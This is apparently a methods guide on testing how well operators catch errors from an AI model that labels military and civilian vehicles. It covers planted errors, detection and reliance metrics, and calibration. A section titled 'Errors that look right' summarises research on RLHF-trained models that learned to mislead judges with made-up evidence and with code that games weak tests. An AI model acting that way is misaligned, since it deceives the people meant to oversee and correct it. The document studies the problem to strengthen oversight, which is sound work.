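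Testers should count omissions separately from other planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. People probably find omissions hard to catch too. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that to catch an omission a reader has to recognise what is absent. A test that plants only wrong facts will therefore overstate how well operators catch errors.

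The direction of an error can matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' own marks were 22 per cent further from the fair mark if they believed the 5 came from an AI rather than a colleague. When it deserved 2, the supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers also rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, so the ratings gave no sign that they would defer to it more. Testers in the cell should plant both kinds of wrong label, "military" on civilian vehicles and "civilian" on military ones, and report the results separately.

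The faulty rationales also have to sound like the assistant. If a tester writes them by hand, operators may recognise the tester's prose. It is safer for the tester to have the assistant argue for the wrong label and then check the result. Testers can prepare a sound and a faulty version of each case and give each version to half of the operators, so that the sound and faulty cases are otherwise equally difficult. They also need to check the sound versions, because an operator who spots one of the assistant's own mistakes there would otherwise lose marks for it.

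As in a prediction test, operators should not know how many errors to expect, but they should be told beforehand that the assistant makes mistakes. Dong and colleagues told their experts that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy" and did not mention that they had altered any scores.

### Why the reason matters

Suppose an operator rejects the label "military" in the ambulance case and writes, "Nobody moves rockets on that road during the harvest." She is right to reject the label, but she has not noticed the ambulance. If somebody does move rockets on that road one night during the harvest, she will reject a correct label for the same reason.

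For each case, testers record whether the operator flagged it, what she changed and, in a line or two, why. Two people who don't know which operator wrote which reason then compare each reason with the planted fault. If an operator flags 28 of 40 planted errors and names the actual fault in 21 of them, she has caught 70 per cent of the errors but given the right reason for only 52.5 per cent. The results should include both figures. She may have flagged some of the other seven by luck and some on a sound suspicion that she couldn't put into words, which is common among experienced people. A short interview afterwards can help to tell the two apart.

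An operator who rejects half of all recommendations at random will catch about half of the planted errors by luck. The reasons operators give for rejecting sound recommendations are also useful. If five operators reject good labels because they think the assistant cannot read images, one slide in the training course might correct that belief.

Corrections need a separate column from detections, because an operator may know that a label is wrong without knowing the right one, or may notice an error and approve the recommendation anyway. Reliance scores measure whether operators act on the errors they notice.

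### Separating sensitivity from readiness to object

Suppose a test contains 200 cases, of which 40 have planted errors and 160 are sound. A flag on a planted error is a hit, and a flag on a sound case is a false alarm.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors flagged, out of 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Sound cases flagged, out of 160 | 16 | 80 |
| Hit rate | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.50 |
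| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.28 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.38 | −0.64 |

B catches eight more errors than A but objects to half of the sound recommendations. Testers can use signal detection theory to measure separately how well an operator tells wrong recommendations from sound ones and how readily she objects.

The theory assumes that every case leaves the operator with some amount of doubt. Sound cases produce varying amounts, which follow a bell curve. Faulty cases follow a second curve of the same width, shifted towards more doubt. The operator flags a case when her doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

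d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its mean, so z(0.50) is 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point 1.282 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.90) is 1.282 and, by symmetry, z(0.10) is −1.282. Any spreadsheet can calculate other values, such as z(0.70) = 0.524. For A, d′ = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81. For B, d′ = 1.282 − 0 = 1.28. An operator who cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0.

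Response bias shows where she puts the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A's c is 0.38, and the positive sign means that she is reluctant to object. B's is −0.64, so B objects readily. Because A has the higher d′, she could lower her threshold until she also caught 90 per cent of the errors and still flag only about 30 per cent of the sound cases, compared with B's 50 per cent. A commander can lower an operator's threshold by telling her to send back anything she is unsure about, but her sensitivity will improve only if she learns more about the vehicles or the assistant.

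Overall accuracy again rewards approving everything, which would score 80 per cent here, compared with 86 for A and 58 for B. Counting only the catches rewards flagging everything. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that found 71 of the 100 errors may have been the best at recognising errors or may just have flagged the most items.

With 40 planted errors, the gap of 0.52 between A's and B's d′ has a margin of error of about 0.75 either way, so A's lead could be due to chance. The difference in their response bias is much too large to be due to chance. The number of planted errors a trial needs therefore depends on the comparison it has to settle. d′ also can't be calculated when an operator catches every planted error or never raises a false alarm, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total for every operator, so a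 perfect 40 out of 40 becomes 40.5 out of 41, or 0.988.

If operators rate their doubt instead of only flagging cases, testers can use the whole range of answers. Dong and colleagues had experts rate their agreement with each score on a scale of 1 to 5. They then paired planted errors with correct scores and calculated how often the error received the lower rating. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct scores. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. The paper reasonably presents the AUC as evidence that experts use the AI critically, but they still missed more than half of the planted errors.

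### What an objection is worth when errors are rare

In the test, one case in five was faulty, and 28 of A's 44 objections were justified. Suppose that only 2 per cent of the assistant's real recommendations are wrong and that A keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates. In 1,000 reports there are 20 errors, and she flags 14 of them. She also flags 98 of the 980 sound recommendations, or 10 per cent. Of her 112 objections, 14 are justified, or one in eight.

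For B the figure would be 18 out of 508, or about one in 28.

A is no worse at the job, and a recommendation she flags is still about six times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. But the officer who has to arrange the second looks will find that seven out of eight were unnecessary, and may start to treat her as a nuisance. Before the trial, testers should do this calculation using the best available estimate of the assistant's real error rate, and show it to the commander.

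The calculation also rests on a doubtful assumption, because people search differently for rare things than for common ones. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. Training does not remove it, since radiologists and US airport security officers show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

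Much of the effect comes from response bias. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people score fewer hits, raise fewer false alarms, and decide sooner that no target is present. Suppose A reacts to rare errors by objecting to only 2 per cent of sound recommendations instead of 10. If her d′ stays at 1.81, her hit rate falls from 70 to 40 per cent. Her objections are now justified more often, about 29 per cent of the time, but she misses 12 of the 20 errors instead of 6. That might be sensible when a missed error does little harm, but hardly when it involves an ambulance.

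Telling operators how rare the errors are would probably not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each block, yet when it was 10 per cent, they missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells.

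Taking a majority vote among seven students made the misses slightly more common. The reason is arithmetic. If three people each independently catch an error with probability p, at least two catch it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Three operators who each catch 40 per cent of rare errors would catch only 35 per cent by majority. If one objection were enough to send a case back, they would catch 78 per cent, but their false-alarm rate would rise from 2 to about 6 per cent.

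An operator's chance of catching an error depends on how rare that type of error is, as well as on how rare errors are overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports results from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. When an item's frequency was above 1 per cent, players spotted it 92 per cent of the times it appeared, but when its frequency was below 0.15 per cent, they spotted it only 27 per cent of the times. Operators who see wrong facts every evening but a false patrol report only once a month may learn to look for wrong facts and miss the false report.

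Researchers disagree about what causes the misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributed many of them to haste and found that people missed far fewer targets when they could correct their answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. The remedies would differ, because a button that lets operators undo their last approval addresses haste but not wandering attention.

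A test in which one case in five is faulty measures sensitivity efficiently but probably overstates how many errors operators will catch at work. Testers can add a long session with rare errors, such as 10 in 500 reports. Twelve operators would then have 120 chances to catch an error, enough for a rough estimate of the catch rate under more realistic conditions, though a poor choice of the ten errors could easily distort the estimate.

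### Planting errors on the job

Airport security has tested screeners this way during ordinary work for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and the system then tells her the threat was fictional and records whether she caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats.

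The method measures detection under normal working conditions, and it also makes screeners see threats more often. There is reasonable evidence that seeing more threats can reduce misses. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. In the real stream, 20 per cent of images were cancerous. The researchers varied the share of cancerous images in a second stream of test images that came with feedback. Raising that share from 20 to 50 per cent reduced misses in the real stream.

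Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people read each case. Planting errors during normal work is therefore likely to change operators' threshold for reporting an error, but it may not improve their sensitivity.

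In the cell, the assistant's panel could occasionally show a planted recommendation in place of the real one. The software must withdraw it before anyone acts on it. As soon as the operator enters her judgment, the panel identifies the recommendation as planted, deletes her judgment from the operational record and shows her the real recommendation to judge. No judgment leaves the cell until she has judged the real one. If the software fails to withdraw a planted item, it must block the judgment. Someone outside the cell keeps a list of all planted items and checks it after every shift.

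Planting errors in real reports is riskier than showing airport screeners fake bomb images, since a screener who misses one endangers nobody. A "civilian" label planted on a real rocket launcher could do great harm if the software failed, and even a successful test delays the real judgment. It would be wiser to plant errors only in exercises, or in invented reports that never reach the shared map, and to stop when urgent reports are waiting.

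Planted errors also need to look real. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners rated a sample of projected threats and found visible flaws in about a quarter of them. A screener who has learned to spot pasted-in images may score well without being good at finding real bombs. Operators could likewise learn to spot planted rationales that are a little too neat. Threat image projection on its own also yields only a hit rate. To calculate d′, testers need cases they know to be sound, which are much easier to arrange in an exercise.

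### Professionals who receive wrong advice

In a representative survey of 1,503 people in the United States, many said they check generative AI output for mistakes, for example by comparing it with other online sources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Experiments with planted errors can measure how well such checking works, and most of the good ones involve doctors.

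PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors left two thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The researchers judged the doctors by their edits without asking for reasons, so a doctor who noticed an error but thought it too small to matter would count as having missed it.

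Training people to use AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others.

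The average understates the damage because it includes three cases with sound advice. If those were unaffected, the doctors lost about 28 points on the three faulty ones. Only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but the published scores don't separate doctors who saw an error from doctors who never opened the recommendation.

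Experience gives operators some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3 and 45.5 per cent of the time. Testers in the cell could also start with a run of correct suggestions, since operators will normally have seen the assistant do well before it fails.

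Some studies look more reassuring because they divide the number of errors by all cases, not just those with wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists with AI advice estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, which the paper reports as 7 per cent. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. To measure how often wrong advice misleads operators, testers need to divide by the number of cases with wrong advice. The study also found that time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but did make the resulting estimates worse.

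Larger errors may not always be easier for operators to catch. In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts' catch rate rose from 29 per cent when the planted score was two points off to 55 per cent when it was four points off. But in *Putting a human in the loop*, a 2024 experiment, people who monitored an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance changed 64 per cent of the more accurate estimates and only 60 per cent of the least accurate. The two results may be compatible, because Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video. Operators need independent evidence of the truth to judge the size of an error, so an operator who never opens the drone image cannot tell how wrong the label is.

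Catching single errors is also different from noticing that a system has become unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told participants the system was 96 per cent accurate. Its actual accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, and finally zero.

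In the last block, the AI was always wrong and participants were right 58 per cent of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, they must have contradicted the AI in 58 per cent of cases. Yet afterwards only 6 of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants' confidence in their own judgment also fell, even though the group that first judged each sound without help did not get significantly worse at those unaided judgments.

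The collapse to zero was artificial, and few real systems would fail so completely, but a tester can still borrow the design. Halfway through an exercise, the tester lowers the assistant's accuracy on one kind of report, such as thermal images taken in rain, from 90 to 60 per cent. An hour later, the tester asks the operators whether the assistant has changed and, if so, on which reports. The tester needs to ask because an operator may object to individual recommendations without concluding that the assistant has become less reliable on that kind of report, which is what she would need to tell the next shift.

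### Errors that look right

Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones, because training language models may remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they don't. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters overlook a mistake, the model gets rewarded for it.

The classic experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained small models on two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing short programs, and had people judge the output before and after the training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. For the programs, 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes and could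 run tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they approved a wrong answer.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitation of ratings for the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, imitation of general chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
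| Programs, passing two very simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had become more convincing but hardly more accurate, although nobody had instructed them to mislead anyone. On the questions, they made up evidence that readers believed, picked out misleading passages and argued for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. On the programs, they wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the students thought of.

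Carelessness does not explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead, it misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause. The models were tiny by present standards and the judges worked under time pressure, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. But operators in the cell also work under time pressure, and developers still train assistants partly on human approval.

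*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends the argument to research done by AI. It argues that such training selects for work that appears correct to human judges, and that the remaining errors will not resemble human errors, so reviewers will not know where to look. The paper does not measure this, but its argument applies to any tester who invents errors, because testers tend to invent mistakes a person would make, which operators know how to find.

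Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with software. A detector that uses a model's internal activity had almost perfectly recognised faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than chance on the models whose misleading answers had emerged from ordinary training.

Testers should therefore include some of the assistant's real errors alongside the planted ones. They can collect these from old reports, as they would for a balanced prediction test, and present them with the assistant's unedited rationales. This takes more work than inventing errors, mainly because somebody has to establish what each vehicle was. If operators catch 70 per cent of the planted errors and 45 per cent of the real ones, the 45 per cent figure is the better estimate of the share they will catch at work.

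## Scoring when operators follow the system and when they overrule it

An operator may approve a recommendation despite doubting it, or reject one that is correct. To score how operators use the system's advice, testers need to know what each operator would have decided without it.

### Deciding twice

To find this out, testers have the operator judge each report twice. She first sees the patrol's report with its images, map and log, but without the assistant's panel, and enters "military" or "civilian". The panel then shows the recommendation and rationale next to her first answer, and she enters a final judgment. Testers keep the ground truth from her until the session ends, because feedback after each report would teach her when to follow the assistant.

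Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in April 2026, 20 used this procedure or a longer version of it. Four showed the recommendation together with the case, including some that used both methods. Showing them together is closer to ordinary work in the cell, but if the operator agrees with the assistant, testers can't tell whether she followed it or reached the same answer on her own.

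Suppose an operator works through 100 reports. On her own she is right on 70, and the assistant is right on 80. They disagree on 30, and the assistant is right on 20 of those. She switches to its answer on 16 of the 20. On the other 10, where her first answer was right, she keeps it on 4 and switches on 6.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final judgment | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
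| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

An operator could also drop an answer that the assistant has just agreed with, but this one never does.

### Agreement, switching and accuracy

The agreement rate is the share of final judgments that match the recommendation. The operator's rate is 92 per cent across 100 reports, but on 70 of the 92 matching reports she had given the same answer before seeing the recommendation. The switch rate is the share of reports on which she changed her answer after seeing it, here 22 per cent. Eight of the 22 experiments reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates.

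Testers calculate both rates without using the ground truth, so neither rate shows whether she switched on the right reports. If her 22 switches had included all 20 reports on which the assistant was right and she was wrong, her final accuracy would have been 88 per cent. If they had included only 12 of those, plus all 10 on which she was right and the assistant was wrong, it would have been 72 per cent. Her agreement and switch rates would have been the same in both cases.

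Her actual final accuracy is 60 + 16 + 4 = 80 per cent. A colleague who always follows the assistant without opening the images also scores 80 per cent.

Some researchers count how often people follow right advice or override wrong advice, and call the total appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations made people follow advice more often, and the increase was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If an assistant is usually right, anything that makes operators follow it more can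 raise a combined score.

Asking operators how much they rely on the assistant is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In the fact-checking study that Sun reports, people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

### RAIR and RSR

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores that use only the reports on which the operator's first answer and the recommendation differ. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the formulas. In words, relative AI reliance is

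RAIR = wrong first answers that the operator changed to the assistant's right answer ÷ all reports on which her first answer was wrong and the assistant was right

and relative self-reliance is

RSR = right first answers that she kept against the assistant's wrong answer ÷ all reports on which her first answer was right and the assistant was wrong

For the operator in the example, RAIR is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 and RSR is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. An operator who always made the right choice would score 1 on both.

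The two scores have to be read together. The colleague who always follows the assistant has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who always ignores it has an RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. An operator who tossed a coin would average 0.50 on each. The scores of anyone who switches without regard to whether the assistant is right will add up to about 1. The operator's scores add up to 1.20, because she switched on 80 per cent of the disagreements when the assistant was right and on 60 per cent when it was wrong. Like a d′ above 0, this is a small sign that she can tell when the assistant is right.

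A change to the system can improve one score and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who received explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people whose explanations listed only the features behind the AI's answer, but a lower RSR than people who received no explanation. A supplier could truthfully advertise only the first result.

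Testers often have too few useful cases to score one person. The operator judged 100 reports, but only 10 of them count towards her RSR, so her true rate could plausibly be from about 0.17 to 0.69. The difference between giving way 80 and 60 per cent of the time could also be due to chance. Twelve operators with 10 such reports each would provide 120 cases, enough for a reasonable estimate for the group. Testers can also run a pilot and choose reports on which operators tend to disagree with the assistant, but final accuracy on those reports will not represent accuracy on an ordinary shift.

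### Relying too much and relying on the wrong reports

In a case-by-case count, the operator relied on the assistant too much for 6 reports and too little for 4. A trainer might conclude that she should trust it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such counts mix up how often a person follows the AI with whether she follows it in the right cases. It adds that the usual definition of too much or too little reliance can lead to contradictions. When people with an AI do better than they would alone but worse than the AI, their results suggest that they follow it too little. Yet researchers who count individual errors in such experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much.

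Their method compares the operator with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who chooses between the operator's first answer and the assistant's recommendation and makes the best possible use of the available information. It uses these quantities:

- **Reliance level:** the share of disagreements in which the operator ends up with the assistant's answer. Hers is 22 ÷ 30, or 73 per cent.
- **Rational baseline:** the better of two fixed policies, always keeping the first answer (70) and always following the assistant (80). Here it is 80.
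- **Rational benchmark:** the score of the rational decision-maker, who can choose differently on each report. If the available information settles every case, this is 60 + 20 + 10 = 90.

The room for improvement is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 10 points. To divide up the operator's shortfall, Guo and colleagues work out the best score anyone could reach at her reliance level. Someone who follows the assistant on exactly 22 of the 30 disagreements can do no better than include all 20 on which it is right and give way wrongly on 2. That makes 60 + 20 + 8 = 88. Then

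reliance loss = (90 − 88) ÷ 10 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (88 − 80) ÷ 10 = 0.8

The operator could gain at most 2 points by following the assistant slightly less often. To gain the other 8, she would have to choose better which recommendations to follow, so telling her to "trust it less" would leave most of the problem unsolved.

The table compares her with the colleague who always follows the assistant and with a more selective colleague. All three gave the same first answers.

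| | The operator | Always follows | More selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the assistant is right, out of 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Holds firm when the assistant is wrong, out of 10 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Final agreement with the assistant | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Reliance level | 73% | 100% | 60% |
| Reliance loss | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
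| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The follower's discrimination loss of 0 doesn't show that he can tell good recommendations from bad ones. At a reliance level of 100 per cent he follows every recommendation, so he can't choose the wrong ones to follow. Testers should always report the reliance level with the discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI whose accuracy was similar to theirs. Explanations hadn't helped, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

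In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that, in every condition the reanalysis covered, they would have scored higher by always following it. Even choosing the better answer every time, their own or the AI's, would have added little to that score. Such a task can hardly show whether explanations help people use their own judgment. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Guo's co-author Jessica Hullman therefore advises researchers to calculate the room for improvement before they test an explanation on people. In the cell, a pilot with first answers from a few operators would be enough to tell whether the reports leave any room for improvement.

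### When the information does not settle every case

The benchmark of 90 assumes that a perfect reader of the material would always know whether the assistant or the operator was right, but real reports are often ambiguous. Suppose a reader can tell only whether a report rests on clear images or on a thermal image taken in rain. Of the 30 disagreements, 20 involve clear images, and the assistant is right on 16 of these. The other 10 involve rain, and the assistant is right on 4 and the operator on 6.

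The best policy is then to follow the assistant on clear images and keep the first answer in rain. This policy gives 60 + 16 + 6 = 82, so the room for improvement shrinks from 10 points to 2. At the operator's reliance level of 22 disagreements, the best possible average is 81.6. Her losses are still 0.2 and 0.8, but they are now fractions of 2 points instead of 10. Testers should therefore also report the losses in points. Otherwise, a commander may pay for a training course that could raise accuracy by at most 2 points.

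Suppose also that the assistant is more likely to be right than the operator on every recognisable kind of report, for example 70 per cent right on the disagreements with clear images and 60 per cent right on those in rain. The benchmark then equals the baseline, and the losses are undefined because the formula divides by zero. The colleague who always follows the assistant is doing as well as anybody could, but his RSR is still 0. RAIR and RSR score each decision in hindsight, so a low score can mean that the operator missed the evidence or that there was none to find.

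In a real trial nobody knows exactly how much the material could reveal, so Guo and colleagues calculate two limits. For the upper limit, they treat every case as unique and assume that the rational decision-maker knows its outcome, which gives 90 here. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, find the better choice for each group, and check that these choices still work on new cases. If image type were the only useful grouping, this would give about 82. The true benchmark lies between the two limits, and with only 30 disagreements testers may not be able to narrow the range much.

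The method can also account for some errors doing more harm than others, because testers set the points for each outcome. Suppose a right label earns 1 point, wrongly calling a military vehicle civilian earns 0, and wrongly calling a civilian vehicle military loses 4. If the assistant says "military" and is 70 per cent likely to be right, accepting the label earns an average of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 points, while entering "civilian" earns 0.3. A rational operator would therefore overrule the recommendation even though it is probably right. If it was right and her first answer was "civilian", RAIR would count her decision as a failure.

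### Asking how likely the recommendation is to be right

An operator whose final judgment is "military" may be certain or barely persuaded. To find out which, testers ask for each report, once the recommendation is on the screen, "How likely is this recommendation to be right, from 0 to 100 per cent?" Unlike a trust scale, this question concerns one recommendation, and testers can check the answers against the truth.

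Testers can score the answers by their average squared error, called the Brier score, as in a prediction test when the assistant's answers vary. They compare each stated probability with 1 if the recommendation was right and with 0 if it was wrong. An operator who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the recommendation was right and 0.81 if it was wrong.

Suppose the operator says 95 per cent whenever the assistant agrees with her first answer, 70 per cent whenever it persuades her to switch, and 40 per cent whenever she overrules it. A calibration table compares these figures with how often the assistant was right:

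| What she said | Reports | Assistant right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| 70% | 22 | 16 | 73% |
| 40% | 8 | 4 | 50% |

Her Brier score is 0.156. Someone who knew only the assistant's overall accuracy and said 80 per cent every time would score 0.160. That answer is perfectly calibrated, since the assistant is right on 80 per cent of the reports, but it doesn't distinguish one report from another. The operator can distinguish them a little, but she loses most of the benefit by being overconfident when the assistant agrees with her. The 10 reports on which both were wrong contribute more than half of her total squared error. If she had stated the assistant's actual accuracy for each group, she would have scored 0.149. Testers can't see this from the score alone, so they need the table as well. They also need far more than 8 reports in a group before they rely on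 its percentage.

Steyvers and colleagues used similar measures in their 2025 paper on people's confidence in the answers of three language models. They compared people's estimates that an answer was correct with the probability the model assigned to its own answer. People's estimates were generally further from the true accuracy than the model's, which Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. People were also worse than the model at giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, which is the discrimination gap. Some of the information people needed was in the model but did not reach them through its explanations.

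In a second experiment, the researchers varied how certain the explanations sounded. Both gaps were narrower in the results where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Because the researchers selected these results afterwards, they show what better wording could achieve, but a working assistant would still have to produce such wording reliably. The finding also complicates testing, because an operator may be well calibrated thanks to rationales that sound suitably doubtful, and lose that calibration when a software update makes them sound more certain.

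Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested the effect of telling users directly about an AI's reliability. They had 272 people judge whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. People without the AI got 78.0 per cent right, and people who saw only its predictions got 79.0 per cent. Those told that it was 80 per cent accurate got 79.6 per cent. People who saw its confidence in each prediction got 82.5 per cent, and those who saw its accuracy on similar individuals got 81.5 per cent. Only these last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, and only they scored above the 80 per cent that anyone would get by always following it.

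Behzad and colleagues made the reliability information misleading for half of the AI's errors, so that it suggested the AI was probably right. The two groups with case-by-case information followed these errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed errors less often when the information correctly suggested that the AI might be wrong. They were apparently relying more on the displayed figure than on their own knowledge of when the AI fails. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly from the other groups', so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the benefit or the harm. Participants saw the advice together with each case, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated from this experiment.

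### When the assistant keeps making the same mistake

People can rely very differently on two AI tools with the same accuracy. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people in the UK diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using the two-step procedure. Each person did 60 cases with each of two AI tools. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of examples of each disease and the other mostly on dengue, so the second tool diagnosed dengue far too often. They chose the cases so that each tool was right exactly half of the time.

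| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| People above one third on both scores | 20 of 46 | 0 of 46 |

People rarely accepted the dengue-heavy tool's advice even when it was right, so the higher RSR with that tool does not show that they resisted wrong advice in particular. On average they abandoned a right answer in 25 per cent of the cases where the tool was wrong, and moved to the right answer in only 12 per cent of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. They had probably noticed how often it suggested dengue and begun to ignore it, which is how von Felten and colleagues interpret the result. An operator in the cell might likewise start to ignore an assistant that labels too many columns military, even when it is right about the rocket launchers.

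The tools were right only half the time, far less often than any assistant a headquarters would keep, and the participants were not doctors, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, testers who use a balanced set with many errors should check that the errors vary as much as they do in normal work, because operators may react to the pattern of errors as well as their number.

### Automation bias and military identification

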